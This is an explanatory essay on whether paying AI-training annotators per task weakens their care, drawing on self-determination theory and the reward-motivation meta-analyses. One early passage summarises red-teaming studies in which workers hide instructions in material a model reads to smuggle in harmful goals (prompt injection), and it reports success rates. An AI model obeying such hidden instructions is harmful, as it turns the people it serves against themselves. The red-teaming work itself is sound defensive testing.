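# Does paying annotators per task make them less careful? Self-determination theory and the human labels used to train AI

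## Paid annotation and the idea that pay can weaken motivation

Paid annotators supply human judgements used to train and test AI models. They compare answers a model has written, write better ones, or look for prompts that make the model misbehave. They usually work as contractors for an annotation marketplace, a company that recruits them online and sells their work to AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the marketplaces that supply firms such as OpenAI and Meta. Recruits range from general crowdworkers to the bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors described in Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

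Nearly all annotators work for money, by the task or by the hour. Self-determination theory, a psychological account of why people do things, predicts that such pay can weaken a person's own interest in an activity. If that happens to annotators, they may take less care where no payment rule rewards it, and developers would be training models on worse judgements than they think they have bought. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

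### What annotators do

The most common task is the preference comparison, in which an annotator records which of two model answers is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset of about 40,000 such comparisons and the guidelines that annotators followed. The annotator sees a conversation between a user and a model, with two candidate answers to the last message. Annotators must flag and skip some items, such as those that contain personal data or ask for medical advice. For the rest, the annotator rates each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and writes at least 50 words to explain each helpfulness score. The annotator then rates one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other and explains why in a sentence or two. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts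 but may not copy anything from a chatbot.

In that dataset, the average conversation is about 2,600 characters long and each answer about 1,700, so an annotator must read around 1,000 words before writing anything. Someone in a hurry could skim, pick the longer answer and add a plausible reason, and the submitted form might look much the same as a careful annotator's.

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave badly so that developers can find and fix the fault. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes how seven expert red teamers, hired through a specialist company, tried to break a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. For each attempt, the red teamer picked an ordinary job for the AI system and a harmful goal to smuggle into it, wrote the hidden text, submitted it, and read the model's response and a record of the tools it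 used. The work takes persistence because most attempts fail. The seven submitted 2,894 attempts in 144 hours, about one every three minutes, and 386 of them worked against at least one model. Persistence also matters for less specialised workers. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers in the United States each took on ten assignments, and against one OpenAI model they made an average of 33 attempts per task and succeeded in 36% of tasks.

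Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer that annotators preferred. They then use those scores to train another model to produce answers that score well.

Some careless labels are filtered out. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements on each item, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the item if those three still disagreed widely. Agreement among the remaining labels was high, which they attributed partly to this filtering. The method is good at catching an annotator who clicks at random, but much worse at catching a shortcut that several annotators share, such as favouring the longer answer, because they will agree with one another.

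Human labels are also only part of what developers now use to train models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents about six families of language models and noted a growing reliance on feedback from other models. Even so, Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest models available. Chalkidis also found few details about how developers select and train their annotators.

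### How marketplaces pay, assign and check work

Mindrift, a marketplace for freelance "AI trainers", pays a stated rate for each task that passes its quality check, however long the task took. In its example, two trainers work on a project priced at $30 an hour. One finishes ten tasks in an hour and the other finishes three, so the first earns more than three times as much. Trainers earn nothing for tasks that fail the check or expire before they submit them. Alignerr pays by the hour, by the task or by the turn of conversation, depending on the project. On some projects, it pays only for tasks that have been both reviewed and accepted. It always pays its reviewers by the hour.

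Motivation researchers distinguish completion-contingent pay, which rewards each finished task regardless of quality, from performance-contingent pay, which depends on meeting a standard. Per-task pay with a quality check falls somewhere between them, because annotators must meet a standard, but only to the extent that the check can detect. Once their work is good enough to pass, the way to earn more per hour is to work faster.

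Hourly pay removes that reward for speed. Mercor's *Contracts*, a help page for its workers, describes the hourly contract as the most common form. Software logs the hours, and the company pays for them regardless of the quality of the work, though it warns that poor work may affect later opportunities. It reviews the logs each week and deducts time that looks idle or unrelated to the project. Other contracts pay for set deliverables, but only after the company has approved all of them.

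An accuracy bonus would tie pay to care more directly. Such bonuses are common in experiments on crowdwork, but the marketplaces' public terms are vaguer. Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, says some projects offer extra rewards for "specific outcomes" but does not specify them. Bonuses are easier to use in red teaming because the buyer can verify a successful attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they demonstrate, and pays members of the public only when they succeed.

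Prizes put most of the risk on participants, who may work for weeks and win nothing. In March and April 2025, for example, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded it, and experts from the British and American government institutes judged the entries.

Annotators get work irregularly. Outlier shows a rate with each task, and the annotator can accept or decline the task. The rate can change within a project, and the project ends when the customer has enough data. Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 openings between mid-March and mid-July 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025), yet many of its workers described waiting weeks or months with no tasks. Tasks can also arrive suddenly. Almost Social (2026) quotes Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and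 New York Magazine, in which workers celebrate a 7pm announcement of new tasks and then ask how long the tasks will last, so they know whether they can sleep.

Checks on annotators cover their conduct as well as their output. Under Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*, the company looks for idle time on the clock, work by someone other than the person hired, banned AI tools, and work that "does not reflect genuine effort or reasoning". The last is closest to what a buyer of labels wants to know and is presumably the hardest to establish. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, annotators often cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent is assessing them, and they have little right of appeal.

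A project can close for reasons unrelated to the annotator. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* lists completion, a change of scope and budget limits as examples. It also lists removal for breaking rules or for late and substandard work. *Project Offboarding* from Turing, another vendor, has a similar list and says that nobody can return to a project after leaving it.

### Self-determination theory

Self-determination theory (SDT) grew out of research in the 1970s that compared acting for a reward with acting out of interest. The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set it out formally in a 1985 book. On their account, people stay motivated and do well when their circumstances meet three needs. Autonomy is the need to feel that one's actions are one's own. Competence is the need to feel effective and able to meet the demands of a situation. Relatedness is the need for connection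 with other people.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students who relied on AI tools, uses the needs in self-determination theory to interpret why some students called their own work empty: project deadlines had left them with little sense of control, and they did not feel competent. Annotation may support these needs in some ways and frustrate them in others. Annotators can choose their hours and decline projects, which should support autonomy, but they follow detailed rules that somebody else wrote. Support for competence may depend on the task, since a red teamer learns at once whether an attack worked, while someone comparing answers may wait days to learn whether a judgement was sound, or never find out.

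SDT also treats motivation as a range, from seeing no reason to act to doing an activity for its own sake.

| Type of motivation | Reason for acting | Example from annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | None that the person can see | Clicking through items with no sense of their purpose |
| External regulation | A reward or penalty that others control | Labelling for the fee, or to avoid removal from the project |
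| Introjected regulation | Guilt, pride or the wish for approval | Rereading an answer because sloppy work would feel shameful |
| Identified regulation | A goal that the person values | Labelling in order to help make AI safe |
| Integrated regulation | A goal that is part of who the person is | A doctor correcting medical answers as an extension of caring for patients |
| Intrinsic motivation | Interest or enjoyment in the activity | Liking the puzzle of why one answer is wrong |

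Everything between amotivation and intrinsic motivation counts as extrinsic, because the person acts for a result separate from the activity. An annotator who labels data because they want AI to be safe is therefore extrinsically motivated in SDT's terms. But because the motive is self-chosen, the theory groups it with intrinsic interest as autonomous motivation. It separates both from working under pressure, whether the pressure comes from whoever pays the annotator or from the annotator's own guilt.

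People who are committed to a cause can keep at a task they find dull. If annotators say in a survey that they care about AI safety, we still learn little about whether they enjoy annotation, and so about whether they have any intrinsic interest that pay could weaken. Organisers often appeal to several motives at once. Outlier, for example, invites people to earn extra income, build their skills and shape the future of AI. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and describes incentives ranging from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. People can respond to an appeal of that last kind because they endorse the goal, even if they don't find the work interesting.

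The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* tries to keep its red teamers from becoming bored by removing those who perform much worse than the others. Under SDT, this would count as external regulation, which may well make people work harder but seems poorly suited to preventing boredom.

### Crowding out, and the outcomes it could affect

Crowding out occurs when a payment or a control reduces a person's non-monetary motivation, which includes interest, pride and belief in the goal. Suppose a person's total motivation is the sum of this and the motivation that money supplies. When higher pay causes crowding out, the total falls only if the loss of non-monetary motivation is larger than the gain from the extra money. Pay can therefore crowd out interest while people work as hard as before, or harder. The loss may show only when the pay stops, if their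 non-monetary motivation has not recovered.

One version of this idea is the overjustification effect, in which people who expect a reward come to see it as their reason for acting and later lose interest in the activity. Cognitive evaluation theory, a part of SDT, predicts which rewards will weaken interest and which will strengthen it. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) applies both ideas to platforms such as MTurk, Prolific and Scale AI. The paper disputes the assumption that external payment improves data, and argues that a task controlled by incentives can come to feel like an obligation.

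Pay can make annotators "work better" or "worse" in at least three senses, which are effort, care and retention. Effort is how many items they label or how many hours they work. Care is the attention they give each item, which one can model as the probability that they judge it properly instead of taking a shortcut. Retention is which annotators keep doing the work.

Effort and care can move in opposite directions. For example, an annotator might complete 20 comparisons an hour and judge 90% of them properly, which gives 18 sound labels and 2 careless ones. If a new pay scheme raises the pace to 30 an hour but lowers the share judged properly to 70%, the hour yields 21 sound labels and 9 careless ones. Effort has gone up by half and there are more sound labels, but the share of careless ones has tripled. The team training the reward model might therefore not consider the scheme a success,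 even though a manager who counts finished tasks would.

Retention also complicates the comparison, because annotators' average care can change even if no individual becomes more or less careful. If half of a group judge 90% of items properly and the other half judge 50% properly, the average is 70%. If the more careful half leaves for better work, the average drops to 50%, although those who remain are as careful as before. Researchers who compare labels from before and after a pay cut without following individuals could easily mistake this drop for a loss of motivation.

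Marketplaces can measure effort and retention from their own records, but they have to infer care from indirect signs, such as agreement between annotators or answers to golden questions, which are items with a known answer mixed in with the ordinary ones. Much of the experimental evidence on pay comes from students, volunteers and general crowdworkers, and it is far from settled how much of it applies to people who compare model answers for a living.

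There are four main views on the causes of careless labelling. The first is that pay erodes the interest in the work that had kept annotators careful. The second is that pay improves the work, since people who came for the money will do more and better work when the pay is good and rewards the right things. The third is that nobody can observe annotators' effort, so any annotator, interested or bored, has a reason to take shortcuts that the checks will miss. The fourth is that working conditions are to blame, because people under time pressure and with insecure incomes produce poor labels. The American union CWA accuses the industry of driving "a race to the bottom for workers".

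## The case that payment erodes interest in the work

When the psychologist Edward Deci began to study rewards around 1970, he predicted that people rewarded for an activity they already enjoyed would do less of it after the rewards ended than they had before the rewards began. The expert view at the time was that they would return to their old level of activity. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, describe how behaviourists, who explained actions by the rewards and punishments that followed them, expected rewards to add to the motivation a person already had, as did the leading organisational psychologists. Most people would guess the same. On this view, someone who enjoys puzzles and also earns a dollar for each one has two reasons to solve them, and the enjoyment should remain if the dollars stop.

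### How a reward can lower or raise interest

Cognitive evaluation theory holds that when people do an activity because it interests them, their interest depends on two of the needs in self-determination theory, autonomy and competence. Deci's account of competence drew on Robert White, who argued in 1959 that play and exploration come from a need to have an effect on one's surroundings. His account of autonomy drew on Richard de Charms, who in 1968 contrasted feeling like the "origin" of one's actions with feeling like a "pawn" of outside forces.

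A reward can affect each of these needs. If the person starts to feel that they are doing the activity because of the reward, their sense of autonomy falls, and their interest falls with it. A reward can also carry information about skill. Someone who wins a prize for excellent work learns that they are good at it, which raises their sense of competence and their interest, provided they still feel that they chose to do the activity. Many rewards are both controlling and informative, and the net effect depends on which aspect the person notices more.

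Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, predict which aspect will have the stronger effect by asking what a person has to do to get the reward. A surprise gift after the task should do no harm, because the person was not working for it. Payment for turning up, whatever the person then does, should also be harmless.

Pay for working on a task is plainly an inducement, and it is no sign of skill because anyone who puts in the time gets it. Pay for each finished task is more controlling, because the person has to reach the end, but it is also a sign of skill when the task is difficult. Deci and colleagues expected these two effects to offset each other, so that both kinds of pay would reduce interest by about the same amount.

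Pay for meeting a standard is the most controlling kind, since it governs how well people work as well as whether they work. It can also give people the most information about their ability, because those who earn the full reward learn that they are good at the task and those who fall short learn that they are not. The same scheme could leave two people with very different levels of interest.

Deci and colleagues apply the theory to deadlines, evaluations, competition and goals set by other people, as well as to money. Annotators face several of these pressures through task timers and quality reviews. Being watched may also matter. In 1975, the psychologists Mark Lepper and David Greene found that adult surveillance could reduce children's later interest in an activity, as could an expected reward.

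The overjustification account explains the same loss of interest without referring to needs. It assumes that people infer their own motives partly as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances. A child who draws with no prize in sight can conclude that they like drawing, but a child who was promised a prize already has an explanation for drawing and so gives less weight to liking it. This can happen without the child feeling pressured, whereas cognitive evaluation theory attributes the loss to the feeling of being controlled.

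Both accounts predict that an expected reward will reduce interest and that a surprise reward will not. They differ more over the effect of how the reward is given. In 1983, Richard Ryan, Valerie Mims and Richard Koestner rewarded people for good performance in either a controlling or a relatively non-controlling manner, and found that the group treated in the controlling manner was less interested afterwards. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts this result directly. The result is harder to explain by self-perception alone, because both groups had the same outside reason for doing the task. A defender of the overjustification account could reply that the controlling manner drew more attention to the reward.

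If self-perception is the cause, any pay that annotators have clearly in mind could weaken their interest. If control is the cause instead, a marketplace could pay the same amount and do less harm to that interest by giving annotators more say in how they work and telling them what they did well.

### The first experiments

In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci (1971) tested his prediction with Soma puzzles, in which the player fits blocks together to match a picture. Twenty-four students each came to three sessions on different days. In the second session, Deci offered one group $1 for each of four puzzles they solved within a time limit. In the third, he told them there was no money left to pay them. The other group worked on the puzzles in all three sessions without pay or mention of it.

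Midway through a session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on the pretext of choosing more material. The participants could continue the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while an observer secretly recorded how many seconds they spent on the puzzles. This time is called the free-choice measure, and most later experiments on intrinsic motivation have used some form of it.

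Between the first and third sessions, the average time spent on the puzzles fell from about 248 to 199 seconds in the group that had earned money and rose from about 214 to 242 seconds in the unpaid group. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and Deci wrote cautiously that intrinsic motivation "tended to decrease" with money. The timing of the break was also a weakness, because people in the middle of an experiment may think they still have to perform.

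Deci's next experiment was closer to annotation because the participants were doing real work, writing headlines for a college newspaper in two teams of four. After four weeks of normal work, one team received 50 cents per headline for three weeks and then heard that the money had run out. The experimenter, whom both teams took for a supervisor, secretly timed the writers throughout. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the other team improved little after its pay ended and tended to be absent more often.

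Deci treated faster writing as a sign of greater interest. That would be a risky assumption in annotation, where a faster worker may just be skimming. The study also had only one team in each condition, so a single unhappy writer or a few bad weeks could have produced much of the difference.

In a third experiment, Deci repeated the puzzle study with praise in place of money. He told participants, for example, that they had done very well on a puzzle that many others had failed to complete. Their interest held up, while the control group's declined. In a 1972 follow-up, he paid some students simply for showing up, and their interest did not fall either. These results fit neither the theory that motives add up, because pay per puzzle reduced interest, nor the theory that money is always harmful, because pay for attendance did not.

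Still, the evidence was weak. Ryan, who developed self-determination theory with Deci, and his colleagues write that every one of the 1971 experiments was too small, and that some results were not what Deci had predicted. In one of the 1972 studies, for example, praise increased men's interest but not women's. Ryan and his colleagues think the 1971 paper would very likely not be published today.

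In the best-known early test, Lepper, Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing. They promised one group a "good player" award for drawing, gave a second group the same award as a surprise afterwards, and gave a third group no award. Some days later, they put out the drawing materials again and let the children choose what to do. The children who had been promised the award spent about half as much of their time drawing as those in the other groups.

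Both award groups received the same prize, so the prize itself cannot explain the difference. For the effect to occur, the children had to know about the prize while they were drawing. The researchers designed the experiment to test the overjustification hypothesis, but the result fits cognitive evaluation theory equally well.

Later work suggests that rewards can also weaken the wish to help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) studied toddlers of about 20 months, who nearly always tried to help an adult who had dropped something. Toddlers whom the adult rewarded with a cube that worked a jingling toy helped less often afterwards than those who had received praise or no response. The finding may be relevant to annotators who say they want to make AI safe, because that motive is closer to a wish to help than to enjoyment of a puzzle. But it is weak evidence about annotators, because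 toddlers differ greatly from adults who have signed up for paid work.

### What the experiments show when pooled

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined the results of 128 studies, all of children or undergraduates. Their main analysis included only tasks that were at least moderately interesting, measurements taken after the reward had clearly ended, and comparisons with a group that had received no reward. Critics who made different choices had found much less harm from rewards.

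They report each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. A negative *d* means the rewarded group showed less interest. For completion-contingent pay, *d* was −0.36 on the free-choice measure, so the average rewarded participant spent about a third of a standard deviation less time on the task than the average unrewarded one.

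If the times in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen unpaid person will outlast a randomly chosen paid one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if pay had no effect. A difference of that size would be hard to notice in any one person, but it could matter to a company with thousands of annotators.

In *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, Lehtivuori (2023) repeated the analysis with 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table compares the free-choice results. The 1999 figures for surprise rewards and rewards unrelated to the task come from Deci and colleagues' 2001 summary.

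| Reward | Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) | Lehtivuori (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For performing well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Unrelated to doing the task | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Cognitive evaluation theory predicts this pattern, which has barely changed in more than two decades. Lehtivuori's figure for completion-contingent pay implies that the unpaid person would outlast the paid one about 63% of the time. The two analyses cover many of the same experiments, so they are not independent. Lehtivuori also used only articles in peer-reviewed journals, which tend to favour clear positive results, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

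The effects are much weaker when researchers ask people how interesting they found the task. In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that reported interest fell slightly when people were paid for working on a task (−0.15) or for completing it (−0.17). Lehtivuori found a significant drop only when people were paid for working on a task (−0.16), and a slight increase when they were paid for performing well (0.11).

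People who have been paid for a task tend to report liking it about as much as unpaid people do, yet they spend less of their free time on it. Perhaps questionnaires are too crude to detect a real loss of interest. Or perhaps people still enjoy the task but now think of it as paid work and see no reason to do it for free. In that case, pay would not have made the task less enjoyable, but a marketplace might still lose the extra effort that interested annotators would otherwise have given without pay.

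A brain-imaging experiment by Kou Murayama and colleagues (2010) adds some evidence to the findings from questionnaires and free-time behavior. Participants played a stopwatch game in a scanner. Half expected money for each success, while the rest received a comparable sum as a surprise. In a later session without pay, those who had expected money showed less activity in the striatum and midbrain, which respond to rewards, and in part of the prefrontal cortex that Ryan and colleagues associate with mental engagement. They also played less in their free time.

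The researchers scanned people during an assigned task, so the lower activity in the reward areas suggests that a loss of interest can affect required work as well as spare-time play. But the pay had already ended, and the lower activity could partly reflect disappointment at losing it.

### When the loss is larger or smaller

Pay for performance has a relatively small pooled effect on interest, but most of those experiments gave everyone the full reward, as if they had all done very well. Marketplaces do not do this. Deci and colleagues found the largest loss of interest in any category, a *d* of −0.88, in six studies where some or all participants received less than the full reward. On the same assumptions as before, an unrewarded person would continue the task longer than a rewarded one about 73% of the time.

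They take this as a warning against rewarding people in direct proportion to their performance. However, the comparison groups in those six studies received no feedback, so the rewarded participants differed from them both in working for a reward and in learning that they had fallen short. In three other studies, the comparison group also heard that it had done badly, and the reward had no significant effect. These are very few studies, but they suggest that much of the damage comes from being told one has done badly rather than from the money.

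Rejected tasks may therefore threaten annotators' interest more than the rate of pay does. Mindrift's trainers earn nothing for a task that fails its quality check, so being paid for completing a task is also a judgment of their skill. A trainer who disagrees with the reviewer, or cannot find out what was wrong, loses confidence as well as money. The theory implies that a clear explanation of the mistake would do less harm than a rejection without one, because it would help the trainer improve.

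Feedback can increase or reduce interest depending on how people give it. In five studies that compared two styles of praise, informational praise increased interest (*d* = 0.66), while praise that pressured people reduced it (*d* = −0.44). "You spotted an error that most people miss" might encourage an annotator, whereas "Good, keep your score up or you'll lose access" might have the opposite effect.

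Payment also erodes interest only if the task is interesting to begin with. Deci and colleagues examined 11 studies that had measured free choice after both interesting and dull tasks. Rewards reduced interest in the interesting tasks (*d* = −0.68) but had no significant effect on the dull ones (*d* = 0.18). An annotator who is bored by comparing chatbot answers has little interest to lose, so the theory gives no reason to expect that pay will make things worse. Deci and colleagues recommend helping people see why a dull task matters, so that they come to value doing it (the identified motivation described earlier).

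The loss does not seem to fade quickly, at least in children. When Deci and colleagues grouped the studies of children by how long the researchers had waited after the reward ended, the effects all lay between −0.40 and −0.53. If anything, they were strongest after a week or more. But tangible rewards did more harm to children than to college students, so the results for college students are a better guide to annotators, who are adults. Even those results come mostly from people who had volunteered for a short experiment.

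### Evidence from paid jobs

Lehtivuori also analysed 42 workplace samples from observational studies, which measured how people's pay and their interest in their work varied together, without assigning anyone to a pay scheme. The results are correlations (*r*), which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

Pay for performance was not reliably correlated with interest in the work (*r* = 0.05), and results varied greatly between studies. Where workers felt that performance pay was more controlling than informative, the correlation was slightly negative (*r* = −0.10), as the theory predicts, but this explains only about 1% of the variation in interest between workers. Higher base salaries were associated with greater interest (*r* = 0.19), as was positive feedback.

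A correlation cannot establish that salaries make work more interesting, since people with interesting jobs may earn more. The weak result for performance pay also does not prove that such pay is harmless, since employers may use it more in some kinds of jobs than in others, and people who dislike it may leave. But the laboratory effects have not appeared in full at work, and anyone who expects them to has to explain why.

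Lehtivuori suggests several reasons for the difference. Laboratory researchers measure interest in a single task, while workplace researchers usually ask how people feel about their job as a whole. The two kinds of study also differ in when they measure interest and in how long after the task people receive the reward. Participants in experiments usually get the reward they were promised, whereas some workplace studies measure only what people expect to receive.

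On some of these points, annotation is more like the laboratory. A task may last a few minutes and have its own price, so annotators can easily connect the money to a particular piece of work. A salaried employee would find it much harder to say how much they earned by answering one email. But like employees, annotators keep earning while they have work, and many depend on the income.

### What the theory predicts for annotators

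The next table applies cognitive evaluation theory to five ways of paying annotators who begin with some interest in the work. It covers only the effects of payment that come through changes in interest, and leaves out money's direct effects on how people work. Predictions marked "Fixed" follow from the theory alone, while those marked "Assumed" also depend on an assumption about annotators.

| Way of paying | Effort once the pay ends | Care while the pay continues | Retention |
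|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task pay | Falls (fixed) | Falls where checks are unlikely to catch mistakes (assumed) | Falls (assumed) |
| Tracked hourly pay | Falls (fixed) | Falls, especially if tracking feels like surveillance (assumed) | Falls (assumed) |
| Accuracy bonus | Falls, unless the bonus gives annotators enough confidence in their skill (fixed) | Falls or rises along with interest (assumed) | Falls most among those who miss the bonus (assumed) |
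| Unexpected bonus | No change (fixed) | No change (fixed) | No change (fixed) |
| Fixed salary | No change (fixed) | No change (fixed) | No change (fixed) |

The theory directly predicts effort after the pay ends, because the free-choice measure captures that. Predicting a fall in care requires assuming that interested annotators read more closely than others and that losing interest makes them read less closely even while they are earning. Predicting that annotators will leave requires assuming that interest affects the decision as well as income. The extra absences at the newspaper Deci studied are weak evidence of this, but an annotator with rent to pay may stay in a job that no longer interests them.

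The bottom two rows need no such assumptions. If a reward leaves interest unchanged, anything that depends on interest also stays the same, however strong the connection. In practice, though, annotators who receive a surprise bonus every month will soon expect it. Lehtivuori treats base salary as pay that does not depend on a particular task, but an annotator who could lose the job for working slowly might feel that their pay depends on every task.

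Tracked hourly pay appears alongside per-task pay because annotators earn it only by spending time on the task. It is closer to the rewards that experiments gave people for working on a puzzle than to those given for turning up. The tracking may make annotators feel more controlled, although some may prefer a timer to the risk of earning nothing for a rejected task.

For an accuracy bonus, the direct effect of the money could easily outweigh any loss of interest, because annotators can earn more by being careful. Self-determination theorists do not deny this. Deci's claim was about what people would do after a reward ended, and as Ryan and colleagues point out, he never disputed that a large enough reward could motivate them while it lasted.

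Deci and colleagues deliberately excluded measurements taken while a reward was still available, because people's behaviour at that point reflects both interest and the wish for the reward. That was sensible if the aim was to isolate interest. But annotators produce their labels while they are earning, and whether they would compare chatbot answers for enjoyment, without pay, may matter little to a marketplace. The experiments could therefore be right about interest and still provide little evidence about the quality of paid labels.

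The findings are most likely to carry over to effort that annotators aren't paid for. An annotator comparing two answers about a medicine might notice that they give different doses, and then have to decide whether to look up the correct one. This is a small free choice within paid work, similar to the one Deci's students had when the experimenter left the room.

Suppose a task takes about ten minutes and pays $5, and looking up the dose would take two minutes, in which the annotator could earn another $1. If skipping the search adds a 5% chance that a reviewer will reject the task, the expected loss is 25 cents. Skipping it therefore gains the annotator 75 cents on average, and someone who cares only about money will skip it. An annotator who wants to know the right answer may still search if finding out is worth more than 75 cents to them. If per-task pay reduces that value to 50 cents,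 they will stop looking things up, although they may complete more tasks than before.

This is only an illustration, but it shows what it would take for pay to reduce care. The annotator must have some interest in the work to begin with, and must lose enough of it to decide against looking up the dose. The checks must also be too weak to make looking it up worthwhile for the money alone.

Annotators paid by the hour lose no income by spending two minutes on the search. If they skip it too, they cannot be doing so to fit in more tasks. Tracking and hourly pay may have weakened their interest in the work, as the theory predicts, but the annotators may also be tired or may never have been interested.

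## The case that payment improves the work

Economists and behaviourists would get annotators to check the dose by changing what the pay rewards. If skipping the search raised the chance of rejection by more than 20 percentage points instead of 5, annotators would expect to lose more on the $5 task than the $1 they gained, and even those with no interest in the answer would look up the dose.

Standard economic models assume that people put in more effort when effort earns them more. Behaviourists expect the same, and they also dispute that rewards damage people's interest in a task. Eisenberger and Cameron (1996), in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, argued that such damage occurs only under "highly restricted, easily avoidable conditions".

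### The behaviourist view of rewards

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce of the University of Alberta pooled about 100 experiments and concluded that rewards do not, overall, reduce interest. *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996), their defense of that analysis, reports that only promising people a tangible reward regardless of how well they performed did harm. People given such a reward said they liked the task as much as anyone else, but they spent slightly less free time on it (*d* = −0.26).

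To show how small this effect was, Cameron and Pierce converted it into time. Using the standard deviation of free-choice times from one well-run study, 2.6 minutes, they calculated that a rewarded person would spend about 41 seconds less on the task during an eight-minute break. With the same standard deviation, the later estimate by Deci and colleagues for pay for working on a task, −0.40, comes to about 62 seconds. The two estimates for this kind of reward therefore differ by only about 20 seconds. The two sides disagree much more about which other rewards do harm.

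Cameron and Pierce advised teachers to reward students for finishing work, solving problems or reaching a set standard. Per-task pay with a quality check follows that advice fairly closely, yet cognitive evaluation theory predicts that such pay will weaken annotators' interest.

The behaviourists later examined whether the effect of a reward depends on the standard people must meet to earn it. Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron (1999), in *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation*, found that people rewarded for meeting a vague standard chose the task less afterwards. Rewards for meeting a fixed standard did not change how much people chose the task but raised their reported interest, and rewards for beating other people raised both. They suggest that people rewarded for minimal or ill-defined work conclude that the task is trivial, while those who have to do something specific and difficult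 conclude that it matters. Mercor's rule against work without genuine effort is a vague standard in this sense, whereas a minimum score on golden questions would be a fixed one.

In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) separated dull tasks from interesting ones and found that rewards increased the free time people spent on the dull ones. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced intrinsic motivation when they were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. Deci and colleagues also estimated a positive effect for dull tasks, though the confidence interval just includes zero. If Cameron and colleagues are right, pay could make bored annotators more willing to do the work.

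Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness may explain why the standard matters. When people earn rewards through hard work, effort itself comes to feel slightly rewarding, and they work harder later, even at other tasks. When rewards come easily, they learn to try less hard. *Learned Industriousness and Intrinsic Motivation* (Gear, 2007), a thesis supervised by Cameron and Pierce, tested this on 162 students, who solved easy or difficult puzzles with or without a reward. In a free period afterwards, students who had earned rewards on difficult puzzles spent more time on puzzles than unrewarded students who had done the same ones. Those who had earned rewards on easy puzzles spent less.

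This theory suggests that annotators will learn to skim in marketplaces that pay the same fee for skimming as for close reading, because they can earn the reward with little effort.

### How the two sides read the same experiments

Much of the disagreement comes from decisions about which experiments to count and how to group them. Deci and colleagues went through Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis study by study, and the table lists the main differences they found.

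| Decision | Cameron and Pierce (1994) | Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Dull tasks | Pooled with interesting ones | Left out of the main analysis |
| Measurements taken while the reward was still on offer | Included | Excluded |
| Extreme results | Dropped about 20% of effects | Dropped about 4%, after first looking for explanations |
| Unpublished dissertations | Excluded | Included |
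| Comparison groups | Sometimes unsuitable, according to Deci and colleagues | Only groups they judged suitable |

Some of these disputed decisions had little effect on the conclusions. Cameron and Pierce had reported their results with and without the extreme values, and say the conclusions hardly changed. When Deci and colleagues put the dull tasks back into their analysis, every significant loss on the free-choice measure remained.

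How researchers classify individual experiments matters more for annotation. Students earned $1.50 for each puzzle they solved in one experiment and 25 cents for each anagram in another. Both schemes resemble per-task pay for labels, and Deci and colleagues classified both as pay for completion. Cameron and Pierce had classified the puzzle payments as rewards for merely working on a task, which they considered harmful, and the anagram payments as rewards for performance, which they considered safe.

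According to Gear, the behaviourists similarly objected that Deci and colleagues' category of pay for performance combined rewards that have different effects: those for each problem solved, for doing well, for passing a set score and for beating others. Deci and colleagues had in fact subdivided the category, but each side split the experiments by the feature most important in its own theory. Deci and colleagues split them by whether people received the full reward and what feedback the comparison group got.

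Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that the behaviourists' newest analysis seemed to contain the same types of errors as their first three. Some of the earlier errors were plain mistakes. For example, Cameron and Pierce had listed one study's effect on reported interest as 2.80, when the correct figure was 0.22.

The two sides also disagree about autonomy. Eisenberger and colleagues found that rewards made people feel more self-determined, which contradicts cognitive evaluation theory. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) replied that Eisenberger's group had confused locus of control, a person's belief that they can bring about an outcome, with locus of causality, their sense of where the action started. An annotator may know exactly how to earn the next $5 and still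 feel that they are working only for the money.

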